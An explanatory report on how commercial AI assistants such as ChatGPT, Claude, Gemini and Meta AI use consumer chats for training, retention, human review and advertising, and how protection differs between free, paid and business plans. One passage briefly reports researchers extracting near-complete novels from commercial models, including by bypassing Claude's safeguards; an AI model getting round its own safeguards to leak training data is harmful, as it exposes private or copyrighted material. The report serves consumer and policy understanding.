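# Privacy as a Paid Tier in Commercial AI Assistants

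## What happens to a chat after it is sent

Commercial AI assistants answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use them, and the best known include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Each uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words. The model normally runs on the provider's computers, so a user's question has to be sent there. The type of account largely determines what the provider may do with the question afterwards.

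A consumer account, free or paid, belongs to an individual and falls under the provider's consumer terms. A commercial account falls under business terms and may be a company workspace, a school licence, or access through the API, which lets other software send requests directly to a model. Providers usually promise not to use commercial customers' prompts and replies to build or improve models (training use). Some of these customers can also get zero data retention, which means the provider does not store eligible prompts and replies after answering. Individuals mostly have an opt-out default, which means the provider uses their chats for training unless they opt out in settings. Paying for a subscription generally doesn't change this default.

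Whether this amounts to selling privacy depends on what the protection consists of, which is easier to see with an example message.

### One message, from sending to deletion

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a comparison of five chatbots by a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, gives the example of a man who has had headaches and nausea for three weeks. He might type three words into a search engine, but he tells a chatbot about his symptoms and adds that he is terrified, that he hasn't told his wife because she is already worried about her mother's diagnosis, and that he can't afford a specialist until next month. He has now disclosed a family situation and a money problem along with his symptoms. Some of that information is about his wife and her mother, who never agreed to any terms of service.

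Along with the text, the provider may collect the user's account details, internet address, rough location and device identifiers. It sends back a reply and saves the exchange, partly so that the user can return to it later. The retention period, or how long the provider keeps the conversation, varies widely. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of six American developers, found an 18-month default at Google, which users could change to three or 36 months. It concluded that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Meta's policy allowed it to keep information for as long as it needed to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own or others' interests, which hardly limits retention.

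The longer the record exists, the more chances hackers, opponents in lawsuits and government agencies have to get hold of it. King and colleagues also worry that the provider itself can use months of chats to build something close to a dossier on a person's life and use it for profiling.

While holding the conversation, the provider checks it for prohibited use. This abuse monitoring continues even if the user refuses to let the conversation be used for training. At Anthropic, according to Christakis, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) watch conversations in real time and can pass one to a human. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier's numerical score for up to seven. It may also use flagged conversations to improve its safety models, even if the user has opted out of training. A question about how many painkillers are too many might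 be flagged, though one about headaches probably would not, and the record of the flag could be kept for years after the conversation is deleted.

People tend to mind human review most. All five providers in Christakis's study reserve the right to let staff or contractors read consumer chats for quality, safety or support. Only Google bluntly warns Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google detaches reviewed chats from the user's account and may keep them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

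Detaching a chat from the user's account offers limited protection, because what the user wrote can still identify them. King and colleagues cite Business Insider interviews with contract workers who reviewed transcripts for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chat data they obtained. Users typically cannot find out whether a reviewer has read a particular conversation.

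Advertising is a newer use. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its Go subscription, and Meta had already started using AI chats for advertising across its social networks. A chat can affect the advertisements a user sees without anyone reading it. A man who confided in a chatbot because he didn't want to worry his wife could see an advertisement that reflects what he wrote, perhaps on a screen they share.

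When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their history. Anthropic also removes deleted chats from its back-end systems within 30 days, except those its classifiers have flagged. Google keeps copies that its reviewers have handled. If a provider has already trained a model on the chat, deleting it doesn't undo the training. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and no provider can reliably remove one conversation's influence from them.

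### Could a model repeat the message to someone else?

Providers train models in periodic runs, so a secret typed into a chat does not turn up in a stranger's conversation straight away. A later model trained on that chat might reveal it, because language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and can reproduce them when given the right prompt.

Early in 2026, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tried this with novels. They gave commercial models short openings from well-known books and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book with high accuracy, as Christakis reports, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent. The researchers extracted nearly all of one novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Many people had assumed that closed commercial models were less prone to this because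 they had stronger protections.

The risk to the man with the headaches is lower than those figures suggest. The researchers knew how the books began, but an outsider wouldn't know how his message began. The researchers also needed expertise and, in some cases, a great many attempts. Models memorise text more readily when it occurs many times in the training data, and a bestseller presumably occurs far more often than one person's account of his symptoms. Developers can remove duplicates, which reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it. Christakis notes that publicly documented cases of mainstream chatbots reproducing identifiable private chats appear limited. In tests of its Gemini 2 models, Google found no personal information in the output it classed as memorised, although its detection methods could have missed some.

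None of the five providers guarantees that its models will never reproduce a consumer chat. King and colleagues point out that attackers have repeatedly got past companies' safeguards, and that models can also infer facts that people never stated about themselves. The chance of harm to any one person looks small, but that person can't measure it or undo the training. For an ordinary user, a data breach or a human reviewer seems more likely than a model to expose a secret.

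### Why organisations get different terms

The same facts can also reach the same model if the man sees a doctor and someone at the clinic types his symptoms into an assistant under the clinic's commercial account.

European data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When the man uses his own account, the provider is the controller and can decide to use his chat to improve its models, though it still needs a legal basis. When the clinic uses its account, the clinic is normally the controller and the provider is its processor. Christakis explains in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that, under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), processors may use data only on the controller's documented instructions. He is writing about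 the cloud hosts and review firms that chatbot companies hire, but the same logic applies when a chatbot company works for a clinic. Training a general-purpose model on patients' symptoms would serve the provider's own purposes, so the provider would need the clinic's agreement, which the clinic has good reasons to refuse.

A business has to protect more than its own secrets. It also holds information about patients, clients and employees, and it may have to answer to them, or to a regulator, if that information leaks. A provider that insisted on training with such data would have trouble selling to hospitals, banks or law firms. Large customers can also negotiate, because they have lawyers and budgets and can take their business to a competitor, while individuals are offered only standard terms.

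This explains the difference but does less to justify it. The man's private chat also contained information about his wife and mother-in-law. A provider that acts as controller of consumer chats can still promise individuals that it won't train on those chats. Anthropic did roughly that until September 2025, with an exception for chats on which users had sent feedback. Individuals mainly lack the bargaining power to demand such a promise.

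### What the companies' own documents promise

King and colleagues provide the most systematic account of how wide the gap is. They studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates account for nearly 90 per cent of the American chatbot market. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links to subsidiary policies and help pages, then opened new accounts to see which documents users see when signing up. Team members coded the resulting 28 documents by hand and checked one another's work. Their categories came mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the broadest privacy law in the United States, with some additions from the GDPR and some of their own for AI training.

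The researchers' main finding is that all six developers appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon than for the rest because it comes from a chatbot notice rather than the company's privacy policy. The policy does not mention AI training, so the summary table marks Amazon "Not Specified" on this point. The researchers reasonably counted it among the six because the notice, in Amazon's Nova chatbot, lists AI models among the services that Amazon may improve with people's interactions.

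One of the paper's footnotes also mistakenly describes Anthropic as moving from opt-out to opt-in. As the main text correctly explains, Anthropic used to ask before using people's chats, and now it uses them unless the person refuses.

The researchers' table lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as offering a clear way to opt out, and marks Amazon and Meta "Not Specified". Their text, however, groups Google with Meta as offering no clear way. The rules were also hard to find. For OpenAI alone, the team had to read six documents, and it often found practices on subsidiary pages that the main policy left out.

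Health information received little special treatment. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal data from chats before training, including names, phone numbers and sensitive details. Microsoft also excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from age 13 but described no separate treatment for teenagers.

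Developers typically excluded enterprise customers' data from training, and King and colleagues call the result a "two-tiered system". In one passage they describe the upper tier as "paying customers", which is too broad, since it would include individuals who pay for ChatGPT. Elsewhere they contrast businesses with the public, which fits the evidence better. They have less evidence about businesses, however, because they coded consumer policies, and their main example for enterprises is OpenAI's statement that organisations stay out of data sharing unless they opt in.

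For his study, Christakis collected the policies, help pages and on-screen settings for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, between 1 and 23 February 2026. OpenAI had training switched on by default for its free plan and its three paid consumer plans, Go, Plus and Pro. Anthropic had it on for Free, Pro and Max. The default therefore differed between consumer and business terms, and buying the most expensive consumer plan did not change it. Christakis writes in his summary that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default, but his table is less definite about DeepSeek, which reserved the right to train and mentioned an opt-out without making clear what the default was or where to find the setting.

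Refusing to let chats be used for training had different consequences at each company. OpenAI users who refused kept their full chat history. Google used a single setting for saved history and training, so users who refused training also gave up saved history. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if users refused and for up to five years if they didn't, although deleting a conversation overrode the longer period.

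At OpenAI and xAI, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply could make the whole conversation available for training, even if the user had opted out for the account. Few users will have noticed this. If the man with the headaches opts out and then gives a helpful answer a thumbs-up, that conversation may still be used for training. Christakis would rather see a separate protected mode for health and similar subjects, which he calls Sealed Mode, than more warnings about what not to type.

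Both studies describe what companies say they do, and neither team audited what happened on the companies' servers. The documents also change often, so any such comparison soon goes out of date.

### The position in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok still trained on consumer conversations unless the user opted out, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, a consumer guide written after Meta launched its Muse agent that September. Opting out takes about a minute per service and is not retroactive. The table combines the guide with Christakis's February findings on what opting out does not change.

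| Service | Training on by default? | How a consumer can refuse | What may continue after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone" | Training on conversations that the user has rated |
| Claude | Yes | Switch off the model-improvement setting | Use of flagged chats to improve safety models |
| Gemini | Yes | Switch off "Keep Activity" | Storage of each chat for 72 hours |
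| Copilot | Yes for conversation activity, no for voice | Switch off "Training on conversation activity" | Use of chats for advertising and product improvement |
| Grok | Yes | Untick the data-sharing option in X's privacy settings | Training on conversations that the user has rated |
| Meta AI (United States) | Yes | No opt-out | Not applicable |

Copilot shows why it is useful to distinguish between the different uses of a chat. Someone who turns off training may reasonably believe that Microsoft will no longer use their chats, but it can still use them for advertising.

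Meta AI, the assistant inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, had more than a billion monthly users in October 2025, by Meta's count. Unlike the other assistants, it gives American users no way to opt out of training, according to Engadget. People in the UK and the EU can object through a form in Meta's privacy centre, because the law there gives them that right.

Whether chats are used for advertising also depends on where the user lives. *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (Meta, 2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 the company would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. In Meta's example, a person who chats about hiking might get recommendations for hiking groups and advertisements for boots. Meta pointed users to its advertising preferences, which change what they see but do not keep their chats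 out of the system. Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to keep them out was to stop using Meta AI. The change did not apply in the EU or the UK at launch, according to MacRumors (2025).

Meta says, however, that it does not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and several other sensitive topics to choose which advertisements people see. It also keeps WhatsApp chats from affecting what a person sees on Facebook or Instagram unless that person has linked the accounts. The headaches should therefore not affect ad selection, provided that Meta's systems classify them as a health topic. It is less clear whether the inability to pay for a specialist is also excluded, since Meta does not list money trouble among these topics. The promise covers only advertisements and does not prevent Meta from using the conversations for training.

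EPIC, an American privacy campaign group, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asking it to suspend Meta's use of AI chats for advertising. The letter complained that Meta had run its AI features for two years before disclosing this use. The email Meta then sent to users contained only a brief line on the change, and Meta never asked them to opt in.

Paying for a Meta subscription doesn't appear to exempt an American user's chats from being used for training or advertising. On 15 September 2026, Meta launched Meta One, a family of subscriptions for its apps. The two bundles aimed at heavy AI users cost $7.99 and $19.99 a month in the United States. *Introducing Meta One* (Meta, 2026) presents the plans as a source of extra features and larger AI allowances. Tom's Guide's *I bought Instagram's new Meta One subscription* describes much the same benefits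 from a buyer's perspective: more image and video generation, more use of the editing tools, and some custom fonts. Neither describes an exemption for chats. That isn't conclusive, but Meta would have every reason to list such an exemption if it sold one.

Meta sells ad-free subscriptions to Facebook and Instagram in Britain and Europe, where it introduced them in response to regulation, but not in the United States or Australia. In the UK, a subscription costs £2.99 a month on the web and £3.99 through the mobile apps, according to TechRadar's *Meta wants you to pay for more AI*.

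Muse, Meta's newer product, is a separate agent that can read a person's email, book travel and make purchases. Business Today's *Meta launches Muse AI* reported at the launch that Meta keeps Muse data away from its advertising systems. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (November 2026) says British users can also turn off training, which is on by default. Meta does not require payment for either protection. Its rules therefore differ between a question typed into Meta AI in Chicago and one put to Muse in London, and the price of the user's subscription does not explain the difference.

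Price is therefore only one of the things that can decide who gets protection. For each provider, we also need to ask what a person must do, and who they must be (an employee, a student, a resident of the right country), before a message like the one about the headaches is safe from uses they never wanted.

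## OpenAI: how protection changes from the free plan to the business plans

OpenAI offers individuals four ChatGPT plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro) and sells organisations two more, Business and Enterprise. Developers can also use its models through the API. The individual plans range from free to $500 a month, so if paying more were enough to get more privacy from OpenAI, some of these plans should protect users more than others.

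The table gives US prices. The subscription prices come from CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing*, a comparison page last checked on 10 October 2026. The three Pro prices match those in OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The other columns draw on OpenAI's help, pricing and policy pages.

| Plan | Price | Training default | How long chats last | Advertising | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
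| Free | $0 | On, with an opt-out | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user accepts lower limits | Consumer terms |
| Go | $8 a month | On, with an opt-out | Same as Free | Yes | Consumer terms |
| Plus | $20 a month | On, with an opt-out | Same as Free | No | Consumer terms |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 a month | On, with an opt-out | Same as Free | No | Consumer terms |
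| Business | $25 per seat a month, or $20 on an annual plan; at least two seats | Off | Until the member deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | No | Standard business terms |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Off | Set by the organisation's retention policy | No | Business terms, with room to negotiate |
| API | By usage | Off | OpenAI's standard period; qualifying customers can change it or choose zero | Not applicable | Business terms |

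Training is on by default from Free through Pro, and off by default from Business up. A two-person firm can therefore get the more protective default for $40 a month, while a person on the $500 Pro plan has the same default as a person on Free. Advertising stops at the cheaper Plus plan. Custom retention policies and custom legal terms start at Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Pricing* page.

OpenAI's instructions for switching off training mention Free, Plus and Pro but not Go. The omission probably means little, because OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* applies one rule to all the company's services for individuals, and Christakis found in February that Go had training on by default.

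Retention barely changes with price either. On every consumer plan, a saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it from view immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons, such as a court order. Files can remain after the chat is deleted. If the man with the headaches uploads a hospital letter and ChatGPT saves it to his library, he has to delete the letter separately.

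Business members decide which of their chats to keep. If a workspace has a retention policy, the organisation decides instead, and ChatGPT's entry in Slack's app directory lists 90 days as the shortest period an administrator can set. The organisation's control benefits the employer but only sometimes the employee, since a company may want to keep records that the person who typed them would rather delete.

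### What users can change without paying

The main control is the "Improve the model for everyone" switch, under Data controls in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ* lists it for Free, Plus and Pro. Users can turn it off for free and keep all features, including saved history. People can also use the switch without an account, and Brigham Young University's guide *ChatGPT privacy* gives separate directions for users who haven't logged in.

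The switch covers less than its name suggests, and it applies only to new conversations. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* describes a separate control for voice. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has another for the full environments it works in, which include the files and tools around a task as well as the messages about it. A programmer who has opted out in ChatGPT could still be sharing those environments. Conversations with OpenAI's support staff do follow the main training switch, and a parent can manage that switch for a linked teenager's account.

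Temporary Chat protects one conversation at a time. OpenAI doesn't use a temporary chat for training, and the chat doesn't appear in the user's history, create memories or show ads. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The user has to choose the mode at the start of each new chat, so it's easy to forget. If the user later saves the conversation, it becomes an ordinary chat and the main training setting applies to it, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

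Temporary Chat is probably the better choice for a single sensitive question, because it also keeps the question out of ChatGPT's memory. The man with the headaches might not want the assistant to mention his wife's worries three weeks later while he is planning a holiday. The permanent switch is safer for everyday use, because the user only has to set it once.

OpenAI can still train on a conversation that the user has rated, even if the user has opted out of training or pays for Pro. It treats the rating as a choice to provide feedback. Including the whole conversation makes some sense, because an engineer can learn very little from a thumbs-down without the exchange that led to it. But a user who has turned off training in the settings has already made a fairly clear choice, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is weak evidence that they have changed their mind.

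For API customers, by contrast, OpenAI keeps feedback sharing off until an account owner in the organisation enables it. Before that, members don't see the thumbs-down button in the Playground, the web page where developers try out models. Clicking the button shares the conversation up to that point, including any uploaded files. OpenAI could likewise hide the button from individuals who have opted out until they agree to what it does.

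### What a business plan adds to the free opt-out

For a self-employed translator who wants the no-training default and doesn't want to depend on a setting, the cheapest subscription is Business with Standard seats. According to OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*, a workspace needs at least two seats, so she would pay for two even if she used only one.

She pays $480 a year before tax on the annual plan (2 × $20 × 12), or $600 on the monthly plan (2 × $25 × 12). If she stays on Free and turns off the switch, she pays nothing. If she wants the features of Plus, she pays $240 a year and can turn off the same switch there. OpenAI has also offered a one-month Business trial for up to five Standard seats, which delays the first payment but doesn't change the price.

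The two-seat minimum makes privacy by default more expensive for a person who works alone. Two business partners who each pay for Plus spend $480 a year between them. Two Business seats cost the same with an annual commitment, so the partners can get the better default at no extra cost. The translator pays twice the price of Plus for it because she has no one to fill the second seat, and OpenAI generally doesn't refund unused seats.

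She could also use the API, which has the same no-training default and no minimum number of seats. If she writes only a few messages a day, it could cost her far less than $480. But she would have to set up an account, keep money in it and find a program that sends her questions to the model. Many translators would sensibly decide that using a switch in the settings is less trouble.

For her $480, she gets a plan covered by OpenAI's business terms and a promise that OpenAI won't train on the workspace's data, according to the company's *ChatGPT Business overview*. She no longer has to find the setting, check that it is still off or wonder whether OpenAI trained on her old conversations before she changed it. If she handles confidential documents, she can also show clients a contract designed for business use, which they may find more convincing than her word that she changed a setting.

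Business does not give her zero data retention or the agreement that American health organisations need before they can share patient records with a provider. OpenAI directs customers who want either to its contracted plans. Her deleted chats normally stay on its systems for the same 30 days as before, and she would already see no advertisements on Plus. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* FAQ, members of a Business workspace cannot export their data, so she would lose that option. She also can't undo the merge if she moves her personal workspace into the new one.

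For one careful person, the business plan adds little privacy beyond the free opt-out, but it makes more difference to an employer. A firm with 50 staff on personal accounts would have to trust all 50 to find the switch and leave it off, with no way to check. Business opts everyone out by default from the first day. Administrators also can't see members' private chats by default, so moving to Business doesn't automatically expose employees' chats to their employer.

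This weakens the charge that OpenAI sells protection from training, since anyone can get most of that protection for free. The charge is stronger for people who don't know the switch exists. They could pay $6,000 a year for OpenAI's most expensive Pro plan and still contribute every ordinary chat to its next model, while a colleague with a company account contributes none by default.

### Free tokens for customers who share their traffic

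OpenAI puts something like a price on data by giving some API customers free usage in exchange for theirs. API customers normally pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. In December 2024 OpenAI began giving free daily tokens to organisations that agreed to share their prompts and replies with it. It had planned to stop on 30 April 2025 but announced in *Good News! Extended* that it was extending the programme, and promised 30 days' notice before ending it.

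The current terms, in OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, keep the original quotas. An eligible organisation gets up to 1 million free tokens a day across a group of larger models and up to 10 million across a group of smaller ones. For customers in usage tiers 1 and 2, OpenAI's lowest API customer levels, the limits are 250,000 and 2.5 million. The larger models range from ones released in 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

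Only an organisation's owner can accept the offer, either for all its projects or for selected ones. The free tokens cover only the traffic the organisation shares, and they exclude tool use and customised versions of the models. The count restarts at midnight UTC. If a request would take the day's total over the quota, OpenAI charges for the whole request. In its example, a customer who has used 975,000 tokens sends a request of 30,000 and pays for all of it, even though 25,000 free tokens remained.

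Organisations can check their settings page to see whether they qualify, but Enterprise customers and those with zero data retention cannot share prompts and replies. OpenAI makes smaller offers for other data. It runs up to seven evaluations (tests of how well a model performs a task) a week free for customers who share them, and it charges less for using certain customised models if the customer shares the data used to customise them.

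The value of the tokens depends on the model and on the mix of input and output, because OpenAI charges more for the text a model generates than for the text it receives. GPT-5, one of the eligible larger models, launched in August 2025 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-5 mini, in the smaller group, launched at $0.25 and $2. At those launch prices, a customer who used up both quotas would save $3.75 a day if every token were input and $30 a day if every token were output. The yearly savings would range from roughly $1,370 to $10,950, or a quarter as much in the lowest tiers. Using more expensive eligible models, such as o1, would increase the savings.

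The upper figure is the maximum for that pair of models, and hardly any customer will get near it. Every request contains some input, so no one can spend the whole quota on output. A small developer may need only 100,000 tokens a day on GPT-5, which would have cost a dollar at most. The tokens are worth their list price only to a customer who would otherwise have bought them. Supplying them presumably costs OpenAI less than the list price, and they may bring in future business as well as data, so some of the discount is probably ordinary marketing.

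Reading the figure as the price of one person's data would be a bigger mistake, because shared traffic might come from thousands of people, or it might be a programmer's test data and concern nobody. If the developer of a wellness app with 1,000 daily users managed to save the full $30 a day, the saving would be three cents per user, and the developer would keep it.

The man with the headaches could be one of those users. OpenAI requires the developer to confirm that it has permission to share the data, and asks it to leave out anything sensitive or confidential. He would depend on the developer to follow both instructions, because the switch in his own ChatGPT account doesn't affect an app someone else built. A developer who takes the offer seriously would keep health conversations in a separate project and share only the rest, which the settings allow.

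OpenAI does not train on an organisation's data unless the organisation agrees to share it, and it rewards those that agree. An individual on Plus pays $240 a year, shares data by default and gets no discount for it. This default is harder to justify for Plus subscribers than for free users, who arguably receive their service partly in exchange for their data, although free users who opt out receive the same service.

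### Advertising on Free and Go

Paying for a plan above Go does make a definite difference to advertising. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced tests in the United States, which began on 9 February 2026 with logged-in adults on Free and Go. The ads are labelled and appear below ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI says that they don't influence the answers and that they run on separate systems from the chat model.

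OpenAI chooses advertisements based first on the current conversation, so someone looking for recipes might see one for a meal kit or a grocery delivery service. It also considers the user's general location and language, and the advertiser's material and targeting choices. If the user has personalisation on, OpenAI can also use past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories and the user's earlier reactions to advertisements, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. When several advertisements qualify, their relevance and the advertisers' bids help decide which comes first.

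Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not the chats. If a user chooses to message an advertiser through an advertisement, the advertiser sees those messages. OpenAI has expanded this option through sponsored agents, which let a business answer customers inside ChatGPT. It began testing them with selected American advertisers in September 2026 and had opened them to businesses in other countries by November, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*.

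OpenAI also doesn't show advertisements in conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, or to accounts it believes belong to people under 18. The man with the headaches shouldn't see any beside his description of his symptoms. This rule covers where advertisements appear, but OpenAI's help page doesn't explain whether something ChatGPT remembers from a health conversation could help select an advertisement in another conversation, such as one about mattresses. He can prevent that by turning off the use of past chats and memory for advertising.

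Users have several ways to limit all this, and they work quite differently:

- Turning off personalisation stops OpenAI from using other chats and past reactions. Advertisements continue, and the current conversation still helps to select them.
- Deleting advertising data clears the stored history and topics, which OpenAI removes from its servers within 30 days. The chats themselves stay.
- Free users can switch to an ad-free version at no charge. They get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation and deep research.
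- Plus and Pro subscribers see no advertisements and keep the full features of their plan.

OpenAI lets people on the Free plan refuse advertisements in exchange for less access. It comes close to stating this trade openly, since it tells users that advertisements pay for more access. Whether the trade is fair depends partly on how much access users lose, and OpenAI gives no fixed number of messages. Still, they can avoid advertising without paying $20 a month, an option Meta doesn't offer its American users.

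Go subscribers pay $8 a month and see advertisements, which they can't turn off because OpenAI offers the ad-free option only on Free. To avoid advertisements, they have to either switch to Free and accept lower limits or upgrade to Plus, which costs two and a half times as much.

OpenAI's own marketing adds another difference between plans. Its US privacy policy of 30 April 2026 was the first to state in binding terms that the company receives purchase data from advertisers and shares some user information with marketing partners, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). The purchase data helps measure whether advertisements on Free and Go lead to sales. OpenAI shares the user information to promote itself on other companies' sites, for instance by showing a free user an advertisement for Pro.

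The Keyword, a trade news site, reported that the shared information consists of cookie and device identifiers. It also reported that OpenAI turns marketing cookies on by default for free users, who can opt out in a setting, and exempts Plus and Enterprise subscribers. If that is right, this is the clearest case in ChatGPT's consumer plans of people paying for a better privacy default.

The advertising tests have become a worldwide business within a year. OpenAI announced plans for Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and by 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and opened the company's self-service buying system to advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. On 21 October,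 OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* announced the expansion, which brought the total to 89 countries, and reported more than 100,000 advertisers to date. The Business Times' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* listed Argentina, Nigeria, Ukraine and Pakistan among the additions.

A user's location affects how ads are personalised as well as whether they appear. OpenAI did not at first offer personalised ads in Switzerland or the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI asks people to opt in before it personalises ads, and until they agree uses only the current topic, their general location and the type of device. The article doesn't name the region where this applies, though the description would fit those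 countries. In the United States, OpenAI used past chats to choose ads from the start, according to its February announcement, which also told users how to turn that off.

Ad formats are also changing, and by November 2026 some users were seeing advertisements while ChatGPT generated an image for them. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reported that one of them, Juozas Kaziukėnas, saw an ad for pet food although his conversation had nothing to do with dogs. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that not every advertisement reflects what a person has just typed.

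Plus remains free of advertising, but that promise may not cover a new product. In December 2026 OpenAI gave every Plus account access to "dots", an always-on assistant that acts without being asked and, in the United States, can buy things. A spokesperson told Digiday that the company does not use information from a person's dot to target advertisements, but did not rule out advertising in dots themselves (*OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*). An assistant that learns a family's tastes and suggests a place to visit every Sunday would be very valuable to advertisers. If OpenAI ever sold placement in those suggestions, Plus subscribers could be paying to avoid advertisements below their answers while still receiving them in their dot's suggestions.

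### Editions for teachers and health workers

By default, OpenAI does not train on what people type into its business products, and it extends this default to people in certain occupations. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists ChatGPT for Teachers and ChatGPT for Healthcare as covered, along with Business, Enterprise, the API and ChatGPT Edu, the edition for educational institutions.

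Healthcare customers can sign a business associate agreement, the contract that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires when an outside company handles patient information on a provider's behalf. Eligible Healthcare and Edu customers can choose the country or region where OpenAI stores their content, and their saved files follow the organisation's own retention policy. Teachers also get protection against having their content used for training, but OpenAI doesn't list the Teachers edition among those with a choice of storage region.

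OpenAI's privacy page gives no price for the healthcare or teachers' edition, so it is unclear whether a nurse or a teacher has to pay. The healthcare edition seems to be sold to hospitals and clinics, since OpenAI directs anyone who needs a business associate agreement to a contracted plan. The price of the teachers' edition matters more to the question of whether OpenAI is selling privacy. If it is free, teachers get the stronger privacy default because of their job, while Plus subscribers who pay $20 a month have to find the setting and change it.

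The protection also depends on which account the worker uses. When a nurse enters a patient's symptoms in her hospital's Healthcare workspace, the hospital's terms apply. If she finishes the same question in her own Plus account on her phone, OpenAI may train on it unless she has opted out. The patient has no way to know which account she used.

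## Anthropic: the 2025 decision to train on consumer chats

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic did not by default train its models on ordinary chats from free Claude accounts, a default that OpenAI mostly reserves for organisations. Anthropic then changed the terms for individuals but not for business customers. This is why the Stanford study counts Anthropic among the six developers that train on consumer chats by default.

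### The terms before and after

Under Anthropic's earlier *Privacy Policy*, the company could train on a user's prompts and replies only if the user had opted in or reported the material, or if its safety systems had flagged the conversation. It could separate flagged conversations from the user's ID and use them to train not only the classifiers that detect misuse but also "internal generative models".

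Anthropic announced the change on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. It applied to the individual plans (Free, Pro and Max) and to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when used through those plans. Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and the API kept their existing terms. Existing users initially had until 28 September to choose a setting, but Anthropic later extended the deadline to 8 October, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that date, they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. New users choose when they sign up.

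Anthropic said in its announcement that it was giving users "the choice to allow" training, but in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) it reserved the right to train on their material "unless you opt out". The contract's wording is more accurate, because existing users found the training setting already on. Sydney Wheeler also described a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

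The table compares the old terms with the two settings people can now choose between.

| | Before the change | Now, sharing on | Now, sharing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary chats | Only if the user opted in | Yes | No |
| Retention period | 30 days | Up to five years | 30 days |
| Chats the user deletes | Gone from back-end systems within 30 days | Same, with no use in future training | Same, with no use in future training |
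| Chats the user rates | Training allowed | Training allowed; kept for up to five years | Training allowed; kept for up to five years |
| Chats flagged for safety | Training allowed; kept for up to two years | Same | Same |

The default was unchanged in October 2026. Anthropic edited its announcement page that month, but the page still opens with the same text. According to the company's help article *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the user's setting still decides whether ordinary chats are used for training. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors legal documents, captured the current Privacy Policy on 21 October. Its summary describes the same opt-out and links the latest revision, dated 10 September, to new disclosures for people in Korea. A model wrote that summary and no person checked it, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with Anthropic's own pages. The new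 rules in the company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) concern what people may do with Claude.

### What the switch does to stored chats

One setting controls both whether Anthropic trains on a user's chats and how long it stores them. When the setting is on, Anthropic can keep new chats for five years, about 60 times as long as when it is off. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic says it keeps these five-year copies in its training pipelines in de-identified form.

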